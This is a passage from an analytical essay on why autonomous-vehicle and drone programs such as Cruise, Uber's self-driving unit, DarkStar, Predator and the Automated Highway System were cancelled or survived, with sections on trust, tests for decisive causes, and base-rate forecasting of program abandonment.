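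The project fitted badly with the shift to safety because its main attraction was extra capacity on crowded roads. Some safety experts told the committee that the project would do little to reduce deaths, because urban freeways and commuter routes account for a fairly small share of the worst crashes. A department that judged its work by lives saved could get more from warning devices in ordinary cars.

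Nobody outside the department could take the project over. The system needed equipment in the cars and along the road, so a carmaker could not sell it without the states' help, and a state that set aside lanes would have had few cars to put in them. Reserving lanes for automated cars also raised doubts about fairness, and it was unclear whether the industry would accept liability for crashes. The consortium's members had to decide by consensus, which made it hard to change course when money or research results required it. The department had also asked them both to promote automated highways and to judge objectively whether the highways could work.

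The committee agreed with the decision to withdraw, but the first reason it gave was that seven years was too short to solve the technical, social and institutional problems. The program therefore ended with its machine unfinished, whereas some people say the carrier drone was finished and lost only because nobody wanted it. The department moved on to the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, a less ambitious program for devices that could be added to cars one at a time and used on existing roads.

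## Loss of trust among regulators, operators and the public

General Motors bought the robotaxi company Cruise in 2016 and funded it for eight years, whereas nobody took over the Automated Highway System when the government withdrew. Cruise began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On October 2, 2023, one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street there. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere and never resumed it.

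### Trust and reliability

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a machine. Reliability is how often the machine does its job properly, whatever anyone thinks of it. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust slightly differently, as an attitude, and treats reliance as a behavior that may or may not follow from it. An operator can trust an automatic system and still not use it if switching it on takes too long or takes more effort than it saves.

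Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the machine can do. Over-trust leads people to rely on a machine when they should not. The crew of an Airbus A320, for example, left the autopilot in control until it flew the aircraft into the ground. Too little trust, which Lee and See call distrust, leads people to reject a machine that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

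Trust can also be too coarse. If people's confidence in a machine barely changes when it becomes ten times more reliable, their trust has what Lee and See call low resolution. Trust can be specific to one function as well. A passenger might reasonably trust a robotaxi to stop at red lights but not to behave sensibly after a collision.

Regulators, operators and the people nearby can each slow or stop a program, and they judge it on different evidence. Regulators mostly see what the company sends them. Operators see the machine at work, usually when it is working well. Most of the public learns about it from news coverage of crashes.

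### What Cruise told its regulators

A woman in San Francisco walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped briefly, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

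Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to the software that handles collisions. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software located her beside the car and registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

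By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise and General Motors commissioned and Cruise filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). That day, Cruise staff met the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, planning to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". A bad internet connection probably disrupted the video in all three meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the officials did not know to ask. In the afternoon, the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials, who immediately noticed the car's second movement and asked about it.

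California DMV (2023) gave a harsher account in its suspension order, writing that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise gave it the full video ten days after the meeting. Quinn Emanuel could not determine from computer records which video the DMV saw, and it did not interview any regulators. Its conclusion that Cruise played the whole video, or tried to, therefore depends mainly on employees' memories and messages. But the lawyers thought it did not matter which video was shown, because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud in every meeting.

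On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, but still allowed it to test with a safety driver. The department based the suspension on its determination that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation" and on its accusation that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

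The crash rate alone could not have justified the first of these findings. This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. The 95 percent confidence interval for a single event over that distance runs from about one injury every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million, a range that could include both dangerous and very safe cars. The DMV could still judge the design, since a car that drives off with a person underneath it has a fault whatever its mileage record. For nearly everything else, the agency needed honest information from the company. After a tense meeting with the DMV and the highway patrol on October 16, Cruise vice president Prashanthi Raman wrote to colleagues, "They rely on us a lot more than we anticipate."

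Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Early news stories had wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and executives became fixated on correcting them. Even after they had the full video, they kept showing reporters a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. The law firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

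In November 2024, though, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The written report, filed the day after the crash, left out the dragging although the form required details of what happened after impact. The charge is hard to reconcile completely with Quinn Emanuel's findings. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the same day as the false report, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dragging. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors, and its findings were provisional. Although companies sometimes accept such charges to avoid a trial, an admission against Cruise's own interest still deserves more weight than a favorable finding it had paid for.

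The distrust also had some basis beyond this one crash. By the time NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, the company had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them because they lacked necessary details about what the driving system had done.

### Operators who trust too much

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. A safety driver was supposed to take over in such cases, but the driver had been looking down toward her phone until about one second before the impact, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

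The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was then about 370 feet away from her. An attentive driver who took a second and a half to react could have stopped on that dry road in roughly 200 feet. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had left little besides the driver to protect the pedestrian. Its system would not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the driver to do so. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Citing investigators' documents, Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize jaywalkers.

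The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Greater reliability can make this over-trust worse, so a safety driver may become less dependable just as the car starts to look ready for service. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its driver catches 99 errors in 100. It will crash once in 10,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times better, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 errors in 100, it will still crash once in 10,000 miles.

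The board held Uber responsible for anticipating this. It attributed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency to an inadequate safety culture. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that Uber "did not make safety the top priority". The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors, so the state had trusted Uber too much as well. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive drivers, and that experts review the plan before the state grants a permit.

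### Soldiers and armed robots

US Army operators were reluctant to use SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun. A soldier steered it and fired its gun by remote control, so nobody had to trust the robot to make decisions. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, but units kept them in fixed positions, and the robots never fired a shot in combat.

In 2008 Kevin Fahey, who was responsible for the Army's ground combat programs, told a robotics conference that the gun on an armed robot had moved when nobody intended it to. He warned that one bad incident could set such weapons back by 10 or 20 years. News outlets reported that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq. The Army and the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, replied that the robots were still there, and that faults such as a loose wire had caused the unintended movements in tests before the robots were sent.

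If that account is right, engineers had dealt with the known faults, and the caution in Iraq may have been under-trust. Nobody can be sure, because robots that stay behind sandbags produce no evidence about how they would behave on patrol. Under-trust can sustain itself this way, since units avoid the use that might have changed their minds. Commanders may also have avoided using SWORDS because it offered little more than a gun on a tripod if it stayed in one place, and moving it among soldiers and civilians carried a risk they didn't need to take.

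SWORDS came before the Pentagon had a general policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued its first, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and its controls must be understandable to trained operators, which is meant to keep their trust close to what the weapon can do.

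Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including ones that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while a human supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. A remotely controlled gun like SWORDS would not have needed this review.

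There appears to be no publicly documented case of a program that ended because of the directive. The better documented cancellations have other explanations, such as the price of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which soldiers were to control anyway. But the Pentagon does not routinely publish the results of its reviews, and the directive could also have discouraged people from proposing weapons, an effect that would not appear in any list of cancellations.

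### The people on the street

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to rely on a robotaxi. They bear part of the risk and get little of the benefit, so they can reasonably demand more evidence of safety than a passenger would, even if both believe the same things about the car. They also rarely have a formal say. San Francisco's government did not issue the permits, and it had asked the state's utilities commission to set safety requirements before letting robotaxi services expand. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise's autonomous vehicles, the city attorney praised the DMV and repeated the call to reverse the expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

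Public distrust of Cruise after the crash began partly with an incomplete fire department statement, which described a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 mentions on social media, its largest spike for any incident. Company executives told one another they were "under siege". They were right that the first stories were unfair, but they corrected those stories with only some of the facts, which gave the public a much better reason for distrust.

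### Which reason ended Cruise

On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and resources needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. The announcement did not mention the crash. GM folded Cruise's engineers into its own work on driver assistance.

GM had strong financial reasons to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion on operations since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million. Chief financial officer Paul Jacobson told analysts that GM had talked to potential investors over the previous year, but that none of the options served its shareholders. He also said that a robotaxi business would need significant capital beyond the $10 billion already invested (Panday, 2024, *General Motors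 plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*). Chief executive Mary Barra said that running a fleet of robotaxis was "not our core business". Ford had left the business two years earlier for much the same reasons, although there had been no comparable crash at Argo.

The timing also suggests that GM left the robotaxi business because of cost more than lost trust. Trust gave GM its strongest reason to leave in late 2023, when California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits and Cruise's chief executive had resigned, but GM gave Cruise another $850 million in June 2024. By December, Cruise was running cars with safety drivers in Dallas and Houston and planning tests in California, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. The June money would last only into the first quarter of 2025, so GM soon had to decide whether to provide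 more.

But the crash made that decision harder to justify, because it raised the program's remaining cost and lowered its payoff. The fines came to only about $2.1 million: $1.5 million from NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, $112,500 to the utilities commission. The lost year cost far more. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the business cost GM $1.3 billion in 2024, with little revenue. Waymo expanded over the same year, so the suspension caused part of the competition that GM complained of.

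GM's internal forecasts from September 2023 and records of its talks with investors could settle the matter. The forecasts would show whether GM already expected to lose patience with Cruise before it could make a profit. The records would show whether investors were put off by the cost of building a fleet or by the risk of another suspension. Transport Topics reports that some investors were interested and that GM did not want to spend what the business would need.

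On the public evidence, cost was the decisive reason GM stopped the Cruise program, because GM had a way back to the road and chose not to pay for it. The crash probably determined when GM stopped. Without it, Cruise would have entered 2024 with its driverless permits, its customers and a claim to be one of the two leaders, and GM would have had much less reason to stop that year.

### Sponsors who were already wavering

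Uber's self-driving program lasted 33 months after the death in Tempe. In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Mathews writes that Uber never regained trust after the crash, but also that it sold the unit while trying to become profitable. The pandemic had cut demand for rides that year, which made an expensive research program harder to keep.

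Cases like this suggest that an accident ends a program only if the sponsor already had doubts. DarkStar crashed on its second flight, and no service defended it after that. Hunter crashed repeatedly, but the Army flew it again when it had a use for it in a war. A sponsor that wants the machine badly enough can continue even after a death. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Tesla went ahead with its plans for robotaxis. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla's customers are supposed to supervise the system, so the company can blame the driver.

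This argument is hard to test fairly because anyone can call a sponsor wavering once it has left. A fair test would use only what the sponsor did before the accident, and by that test GM does not look like a wavering sponsor. Its executives had spoken of $50 billion in annual revenue from Cruise by the end of the decade, according to NBC Washington's *From growth to gone*, and Cruise was preparing to expand to more cities. GM cut its spending on Cruise only after the crash. Jacobson said GM had reassessed its strategy over "the past year", a period that began after Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road.

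## Which reason decided the outcome

GM could have blamed the end of Cruise's robotaxis on both a crash and a weak business case, but it cited only the business case in its announcement. Most cancelled programs had several problems by the time they ended, and their sponsors usually named one or two. Comparing what sponsors did, and looking at similar programs that survived, helps show which problem mattered most.

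### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

"Affordability" is a common explanation but a poor guide to the actual cause, because technical faults, lost permits and a service's lack of interest can all look like money problems in the end. "Changed priorities" is even less informative, because every sponsor that cancels a program moves its money elsewhere, whatever its motive.

Sponsors also have reasons to prefer these explanations. A manufacturer can dispute the claim that its machine does not work, as Euro Hawk's makers did, but can hardly dispute a budget. An official who blames money does not have to admit approving a bad design. An explanation deserves more weight when it is inconvenient for the person giving it, as when Ford's finance chief told analysts that the company had plenty of cash.

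Even people close to the programs may not know which reason decided the outcome. Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House subcommittee on military procurement, opened a 1997 hearing by saying that billions of dollars had produced very few usable drones. He said he did not know whether to blame changes in requirements, management, buying methods or budgets (*Statement of the Honorable Duncan Hunter*, 1997).

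### Two tests

The repair test is whether the cancelled program would have survived if someone had fixed this one problem and left the others alone. The survivor test is whether any other program had the same problem, about as badly, and survived.

The repair test usually requires a guess, unless someone actually fixed the problem. Hunter's engineers fixed its wing controls, but production did not restart. The test can also mislead. If two problems are each serious enough to end a program, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither looks decisive. If the program could have survived either problem but not both, fixing either one would have saved it, so both look decisive.

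The survivor test relies on actual events, but its results may not apply to other programs. If a drone stayed in service after 20 crashes, then 20 crashes do not always end a program. They may still have ended another one that had less money or fewer supporters, so the best comparisons are between programs that were nearly alike.

DarkStar and Global Hawk were similar programs with different outcomes. Both were high-altitude reconnaissance drones that the Pentagon tested through its demonstration process in the 1990s, both had a price target of $10 million per aircraft, and both lost a prototype in a crash. DarkStar's projected price was 37 percent over the target when the Pentagon cancelled it. Global Hawk's cost had risen by almost 50 percent by 1999, as GAO told Congress in 2004, but the Pentagon kept it. Missing the price target therefore cannot by itself explain DarkStar's cancellation.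 The clearest remaining difference is that DarkStar was still unstable in the air, while GAO reported in 1999 that Global Hawks had flown more than 135 hours and used many components from proven aircraft.

### Pioneer

Pioneer was a small propeller-driven drone that the US Navy bought in a hurry in the mid-1980s, mainly to spot targets for its battleships' guns. Israeli forces had flown its predecessors successfully over land, so the Navy sent it to sea without an operational test.

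GAO (1990) reported that Pioneer's engines failed and that one ship's radio interfered with the drone's controls, so the crew had to turn the radio off during flights. The ship's superstructure also blocked contact with the drone, and the ship had to maneuver to keep it out of the blind spot. The Navy refitted the wings with foam so that a crashed Pioneer would float until someone could collect it. By September 1990 Pioneers had crashed 21 times, 14 of them during operations at sea. The Navy had first paid $56 million for nine systems, according to GAO, and had then spent about $50 million redesigning almost the whole system, but Pioneer still did not meet its requirements.

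By then Pioneer crews were already in the Persian Gulf. *Pioneer Short Range (SR) UAV*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page, lists 545 flights between August 1990 and the end of the Gulf War, with 12 aircraft destroyed and 18 damaged. That is about one aircraft destroyed for every 140 hours in the air. Commanders still praised it. After one battleship had shelled Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, the crew of another flew a Pioneer low over the Iraqi defenders, who waved handkerchiefs and bedsheets to surrender. According to GAO's summary of the military's own reports, which is less admiring than the FAS page, Pioneer needed too much maintenance, had trouble in rain and could not keep up with mechanized forces.

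The Navy had bought Pioneer as a three-year stopgap, according to a 1998 audit by the Department of Defense. It was still flying in late 1999, partly because Hunter, its intended successor, was late.

Hunter came from the same foreign contractor as Pioneer, and the Pentagon ordered both drones before testing them under realistic conditions. By the time the Pentagon stopped buying Hunter, Hunter had crashed about as often as Pioneer had by 1990, so the number of crashes does not explain why the Pentagon kept only Pioneer. Pioneer already had units that used it and a job that nothing else was ready to do. It was also far cheaper to keep, because the Navy and Marines already had their nine systems, while the Pentagon expected Hunter to cost $2.1 billion. The cost difference weakens the comparison, because the Pentagon might not have kept Pioneer either if it had cost $2 billion.

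### Predator and its descent

Pioneer also outlasted a drone that was in some ways much better. Amber was the work of Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer who had started a company in his garage in California. DARPA began paying for its development in 1984. Vincent (2019), in *Innovation, technology and security*, reports that Amber stayed in the air for nearly 40 hours in a 1988 demonstration. Pioneer could manage about four. A DARPA employee recalled that by the end of the program Amber had flown 650 hours without a loss. (A test in 1987 had destroyed one, so he probably meant a later stretch.)

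The Navy had agreed to take over Amber if it worked. Then Congress halved the military's drone budget for 1988 and told the Pentagon to merge programs, and the Navy kept Pioneer instead. In 1989 Amber also lost the competition that Hunter later won, and Karem's company collapsed the next year.

Vincent's explanation is mainly doctrinal. The services did not want to provide the prepared airfields and skilled operators that Amber needed, and they had no plans that called for such long flights. Budget cuts were the immediate cause, but Vincent thinks more money would have been at least as likely to keep Amber in endless development as to put it into service.

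Karem had meanwhile designed a heavier, less capable version for export, the Gnat 750, which first flew in 1989. General Atomics bought what was left of his company for $1.85 million and hired him. In 1993 the new CIA director, James Woolsey, wanted live pictures of the war in Bosnia, where clouds often blocked satellites' view and Serbian forces hid their weapons before a satellite passed overhead. The Pentagon told him a prototype drone would take six years and cost $500 million. Woolsey called Karem, whose work he already knew, and General Atomics agreed to supply the Gnat for about $5 million. In 1994 the CIA's Gnats completed only 12 of their first 30 missions over Bosnia because of bad weather and faulty data links, but their video reached Washington.

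Predator was a larger Gnat with a satellite link. Civilian Pentagon officials wrote its requirements on a single page, and Congress paid for it directly, so no service had to ask for it. Representative Jerry Lewis, whose district included the manufacturer, supported it. General Atomics won the contract in January 1994, and by the summer of 1995 Predators were over Bosnia. Their crews lost two of the ten aircraft on that first tour. For about a year after Predator returned in March 1996, weather and maintenance trouble grounded 60 percent of its scheduled flights.

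Commanders kept asking for Predator, and the Army and Navy began drafting their own requirements. The Air Force, which had mostly stayed out of the demonstration, then took control of the program. Vincent attributes this largely to fear that another service would get the drone. Whittle (2011), in *Predator's Big Safari*, gives more credit to the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, who worried about the retirement of the service's reconnaissance jets. Fogleman already wanted Predator within months of taking office in October 1994, before its success over Bosnia, so rivalry was probably not his only motive. But Whittle's publisher was an institute founded by the Air Force Association, and even his account confirms that civilian reformers, not the Air Force, started the program.

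Predator went on to fail its tests. In 2001 the Pentagon's test office called it "not operationally effective or suitable", according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002). Crews could not launch it in rain, snow or fog, and the Pentagon had lost about 20 aircraft. AccessWDUN reported in 2002 that users worked around the faults, for example by flying it only in perfect weather. John Pike, a military analyst, told the outlet that the Air Force had judged it "worth trying to fix".

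### Eleven cancelled programs

The table applies both tests to the cancelled programs described so far. "Stated" means the sponsor or a senior official gave the reason publicly. "Contributing" means the problem made cancellation more likely. "Probably decisive" means fixing that problem alone would probably have saved the program. A question mark means a careful reader might reverse the judgment.

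| Program | Technical | Cost | Doctrine | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila | Probably decisive | Contributing | – | – |
| Hunter | Stated, contributing | Contributing | Stated, probably decisive (?) | – |
| DarkStar | Stated, probably decisive (?) | Stated, contributing | Contributing | – |
| Euro Hawk | Stated, probably decisive (?) | Contributing | – | Contributing |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Contributing | Stated, probably decisive | – | – |
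| Argo AI | Stated, contributing | Stated, probably decisive | – | – |
| OSAM-1 | Stated, probably decisive (?) | Stated, contributing | Stated, probably decisive (?) | – |
| Carrier strike drone | – | Stated, contributing | Probably decisive (?) | – |
| Automated Highway System | Contributing | Contributing | Stated, probably decisive | Contributing |
| Cruise | Contributing | Stated, probably decisive | – | Contributing |
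| Uber's self-driving unit | Contributing | Probably decisive (?) | – | Contributing |

Six of the eleven rows have a question mark. Euro Hawk's obstacle was missing proof of safety, which is technical under the definitions used here, though a reader could reasonably call it a regulator's lack of trust. DarkStar might have failed even if it had flown well, because no service wanted it. The carrier drone's coding is based on the inference that price was not the main obstacle to the strike drone, since the Navy tolerated an expensive tanker. For Uber, it is hard to tell how much the death in Tempe still mattered by the time of the sale.

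OSAM-1 has two reasons marked as decisive because fixing either problem might have saved the mission. Congress kept funding it against NASA's wishes, so it would probably have launched if the hardware had been ready on time. If NASA had wanted the mission more, it might have paid for one more delay.

The table gives a stated reason for nine programs. Sponsors named cost in six of them, and cost was probably decisive in three of those six. This fits the suspicion that sponsors often cite "affordability" when the deciding reason is something else, but the same suspicion guided the coding, so the table is not independent evidence for it.

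Lack of trust did not decide the outcome of any of these programs. This may be partly because of the definitions, since Cruise's lost year appears in the accounts as a cost. It may also be because distrust can stop a sponsor from starting a program, and programs that never started are not counted here.

The sample is small and not random, since it includes only programs with public audits, court records or earnings calls. Ten of the eleven are American. One of the nine cancelled drones on GAO's 1999 list is a classified program that GAO did not name, and other classified programs may have ended for different reasons. The survivors are an even narrower group, mostly military drones. The table shows that a problem does not always end a program, but not how often it does.

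### When technical trouble ends a program

Technical trouble appears in ten of the eleven rows, but it was probably decisive in only four. Surviving programs also had plenty of it, including Pioneer, Predator and Shadow. Operational tests found Shadow, an Army drone, unsuitable and too easy to shoot down, yet GAO listed it among the drones in use in 2004. The problem went well beyond drones. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, found seven of the 14 systems it reported on in fiscal year 2004 unsuitable for use in the field, and complained that more and more such systems were going to the troops anyway.

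The drone programs that survived had users with an immediate need. The Navy needed to aim its battleships' guns, and commanders in Bosnia needed to see what was happening on the ground. Amber worked better than Pioneer but had no such user, and it went into storage. This suggests that technical trouble ends a program mainly when no user urgently needs the machine.

The cancelled programs only partly support the idea that programs fail for lack of a committed backer. It fits DarkStar, which no service defended, and OSAM-1, which had no committed partner. Aquila and Euro Hawk are exceptions, since the Army backed Aquila with money and a faster schedule for years, and Germany wanted Euro Hawk as a replacement for aging aircraft.

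These exceptions point to two further conditions. The first is that the machine has to be useful before it is finished. Predator could deliver good video in fair weather, and that was enough for its users. Aquila almost never met all its requirements in testing. A wartime commander might still have accepted it as a simple flying camera, but the Army never had a chance to find out. Shadow's managers avoided some of this difficulty at the start by limiting the program to capabilities the Army had to have, and they accepted a less capable camera so they could use existing technology.

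The other condition is that the users can accept the risk themselves. In an October 2001 briefing published by FAS, a Pentagon official called drones "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some, especially if the alternative was losing a crew. A Predator that crashed in hostile territory mostly cost the Air Force money. Euro Hawk would have flown in the same skies as airliners, and Cruise's cars drove among pedestrians. Regulators had to consider the people who might be hurt, however much users wanted the machines.

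Robotaxi companies have no commander asking for the vehicle, so much depends on how long the owner is willing to wait for a profit. Waymo also had to pay for cars, maps and depots before it could expect one, but Alphabet kept funding it after Ford stopped funding Argo and GM stopped funding Cruise. High costs and a distant return therefore did not make cancellation inevitable for Argo or Cruise. Waymo may also have had better technology, which would help explain why Alphabet was willing to wait.

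Powerful backers can keep a program going without users, but perhaps not for long. In 2003 officials in the defense secretary's office stopped the Air Force from ending its combat drone program, and GAO told Congress the next year that this might have saved it. The program lasted only until 2006. Predator also began with backers outside the services, but it reached commanders in a war within 18 months of the contract, and their requests gave the services a reason to want it.

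This explanation can be made to fit any outcome by deciding afterward that the programs that survived must have had keen users. A fair test would use only evidence from before the decision, such as requests from commanders or money that a service moved from its other projects. Such evidence can be hard to interpret at the time. In a dissertation published in June 2000, Ehrhard wrote that Predator's limitations left its long-term viability "in question". That month General John Jumper, who ran the Air Force's combat command, ordered engineers to arm it with missiles, and a Predator fired one in Afghanistan on the first night of the war in October 2001.

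## How often autonomy programs are abandoned

In June 2000, Ehrhard had good reason to doubt Predator's future, because the Pentagon had abandoned most of the drones it had tried to build since the Vietnam War. The base rate of abandonment, meaning the share of comparable past programs that were abandoned, is useful because people who run autonomy programs rarely expect them to be cancelled. But the rate depends heavily on the reference class, the group of past programs being counted. Across plausible reference classes, it ranges from about 12 percent to nearly 80 percent.

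### The inside view and the outside view

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that forecasters focus on the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman had seen this a few years earlier, while helping to write a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. The team members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how other groups had fared after reaching the same stage. The man recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had ignored this in his own estimate a few minutes before. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

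Kahneman later used "inside view" for an estimate based on a project's own details and "outside view" for one based on the record of similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses comparable past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and estimates where the new project will probably fall in it. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

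Flyvbjerg's best-known figures compare the final cost of roads, bridges and railways with their budgets, so they cover only finished projects. Forecasting whether a program will finish requires a reference class that includes abandoned ones, and records of those are harder to find.

### Eight drones in April 1997

When Rodrigues of GAO testified to Congress in April 1997, he counted eight American drone programs since Aquila began in 1979. The Pentagon had terminated three of them, Aquila, Hunter and the Medium Range drone, and only Pioneer was in service. Outrider, Global Hawk and DarkStar were still in development, and Predator was moving into low-rate production.

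Pioneer was the only success on this list, which gives a success rate of 13 percent if all eight programs are counted, or 25 percent if only the four with known outcomes are. The lower figure treats the unfinished programs as failures, and the higher one assumes that they will succeed as often as the finished ones did.

Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, meaning that the record stops before the outcome is known. The cautious way to handle them is to calculate the rate twice, once assuming they all fail and once assuming they all succeed. In April 1997 that gave a range from 1 in 8 to 5 in 8. Narrowing the range would have required an assumption about the four unfinished programs.

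Three of the eight programs eventually succeeded. The Pentagon declined to buy Outrider and ended DarkStar, while the Air Force kept Predator and sent Global Hawk over Afghanistan in late 2001, before its development was complete. These counts depend on definitions. If Predator's deployment dates from September 1996, two drones were already in service when Rodrigues testified. Counting Hunter as a success, because the Army flew it over Kosovo after the cancellation, raises the final total to four.

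### Fielded, cancelled or still running

The cautious range doesn't account for how long each program had been running. A drone still in development after one year is normal, but one still in development after eight years is probably in trouble. To use this information, a forecaster has to track how many programs at each age are in service, cancelled, or still in development. Entering service and being cancelled before deployment are competing outcomes, because each rules out the other.

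For each year *t* of a program's life, let *n* be the number of programs still running and under observation when the year begins. Let *f* be the number that enter service during the year and *c* the number that sponsors cancel. *S*(*t*) is the share still running after *t* years, starting from *S*(0) = 1, and *F*(*t*) is the share that have entered service by then, starting from *F*(0) = 0.

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + *S*(*t* − 1) × *f*/*n*

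*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) × (1 − (*f* + *c*)/*n*)

The cumulative share cancelled follows the same rule as *F*, with *c* in place of *f*, and the three shares always add up to one. A censored program counts in *n* up to the age at which its record stops, then leaves the calculation without counting as a success or a failure.

A calculation made in April 1997 would have started with Pioneer, which the Navy sent to sea within about a year of ordering it, so *F*(1) was 1/8 and *S*(1) was 7/8. The four unfinished programs were no more than about three years old, so they dropped out of the calculation before the fifth year, leaving three. The Pentagon had ended one of these, the Medium Range drone, by its seventh year, which makes the estimated share cancelled 7/8 × 1/3, or 29 percent. Hunter and Aquila ended over the next two years of program age, raising the estimate to 7/8. The table compares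 these estimates with what happened to the eight programs.

| Years since start | Fielded, estimate from 1997 data | Cancelled, estimate from 1997 data | Fielded, actual | Cancelled, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| 5 | 13% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 | 13% | 29% | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 13% | 88% | 38% | 63% |

The formula's arithmetic was right, but its estimate was too pessimistic. It assumes that a young program has the same prospects as the older ones had at that age. Unlike the older programs, however, all four young ones were going through the Pentagon's new demonstration process. Two of them entered service, compared with one of the four older drones. That difference is far too small to show that the new process worked better, but it was enough to make the estimate wrong.

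The estimate also understated the risk of cancellation in the early years. Nobody had cancelled any of the older programs in less than five years, so the data from 1997 implied that a sponsor would never cancel one that early. Outrider then lasted only about two years.

Treating cancelled programs as censored is a common mistake that overstates the share fielded. The standard method for a single outcome, which medical researchers use to estimate patient survival, drops cases that leave the study and assumes they could still have had the outcome later. Applied to the final record of the eight drones, it gives a fielded share of about 50 percent after nine years, when the true share was 38 percent. The higher figure estimates the share that would have entered service if no sponsor had cancelled a drone.

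### Who draws up the list

Rodrigues's eight programs were the ones GAO chose to describe to Congress, and other officials chose different ones. GAO's 1999 list included nine cancelled programs, three of which were already among the eight. The other six were Amber, Compass Cope, Compass Dwell, Condor, Raptor and a classified program that had cost about $1 billion. Adding these six to the eight gives 3 successes in 14 programs, or 21 percent.

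This longer list is worse than the shorter one for estimating a success rate. GAO listed the extra programs because they had failed, so including them could only lower the rate. A fair extension would have added every drone program of the period, whatever its outcome.

Labs and Christman published a different table of 11 programs for the Congressional Budget Office in 1998. They included Amber but none of the other five cancelled programs, along with two drones that had seen use but that GAO had left out, the Lightning Bug, which began in 1964, and the CIA's Gnat 750. Counting later outcomes, 5 of these 11 programs produced a drone that entered service.

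| List | Programs | Fielded | Share fielded |
|---|---|---|---|
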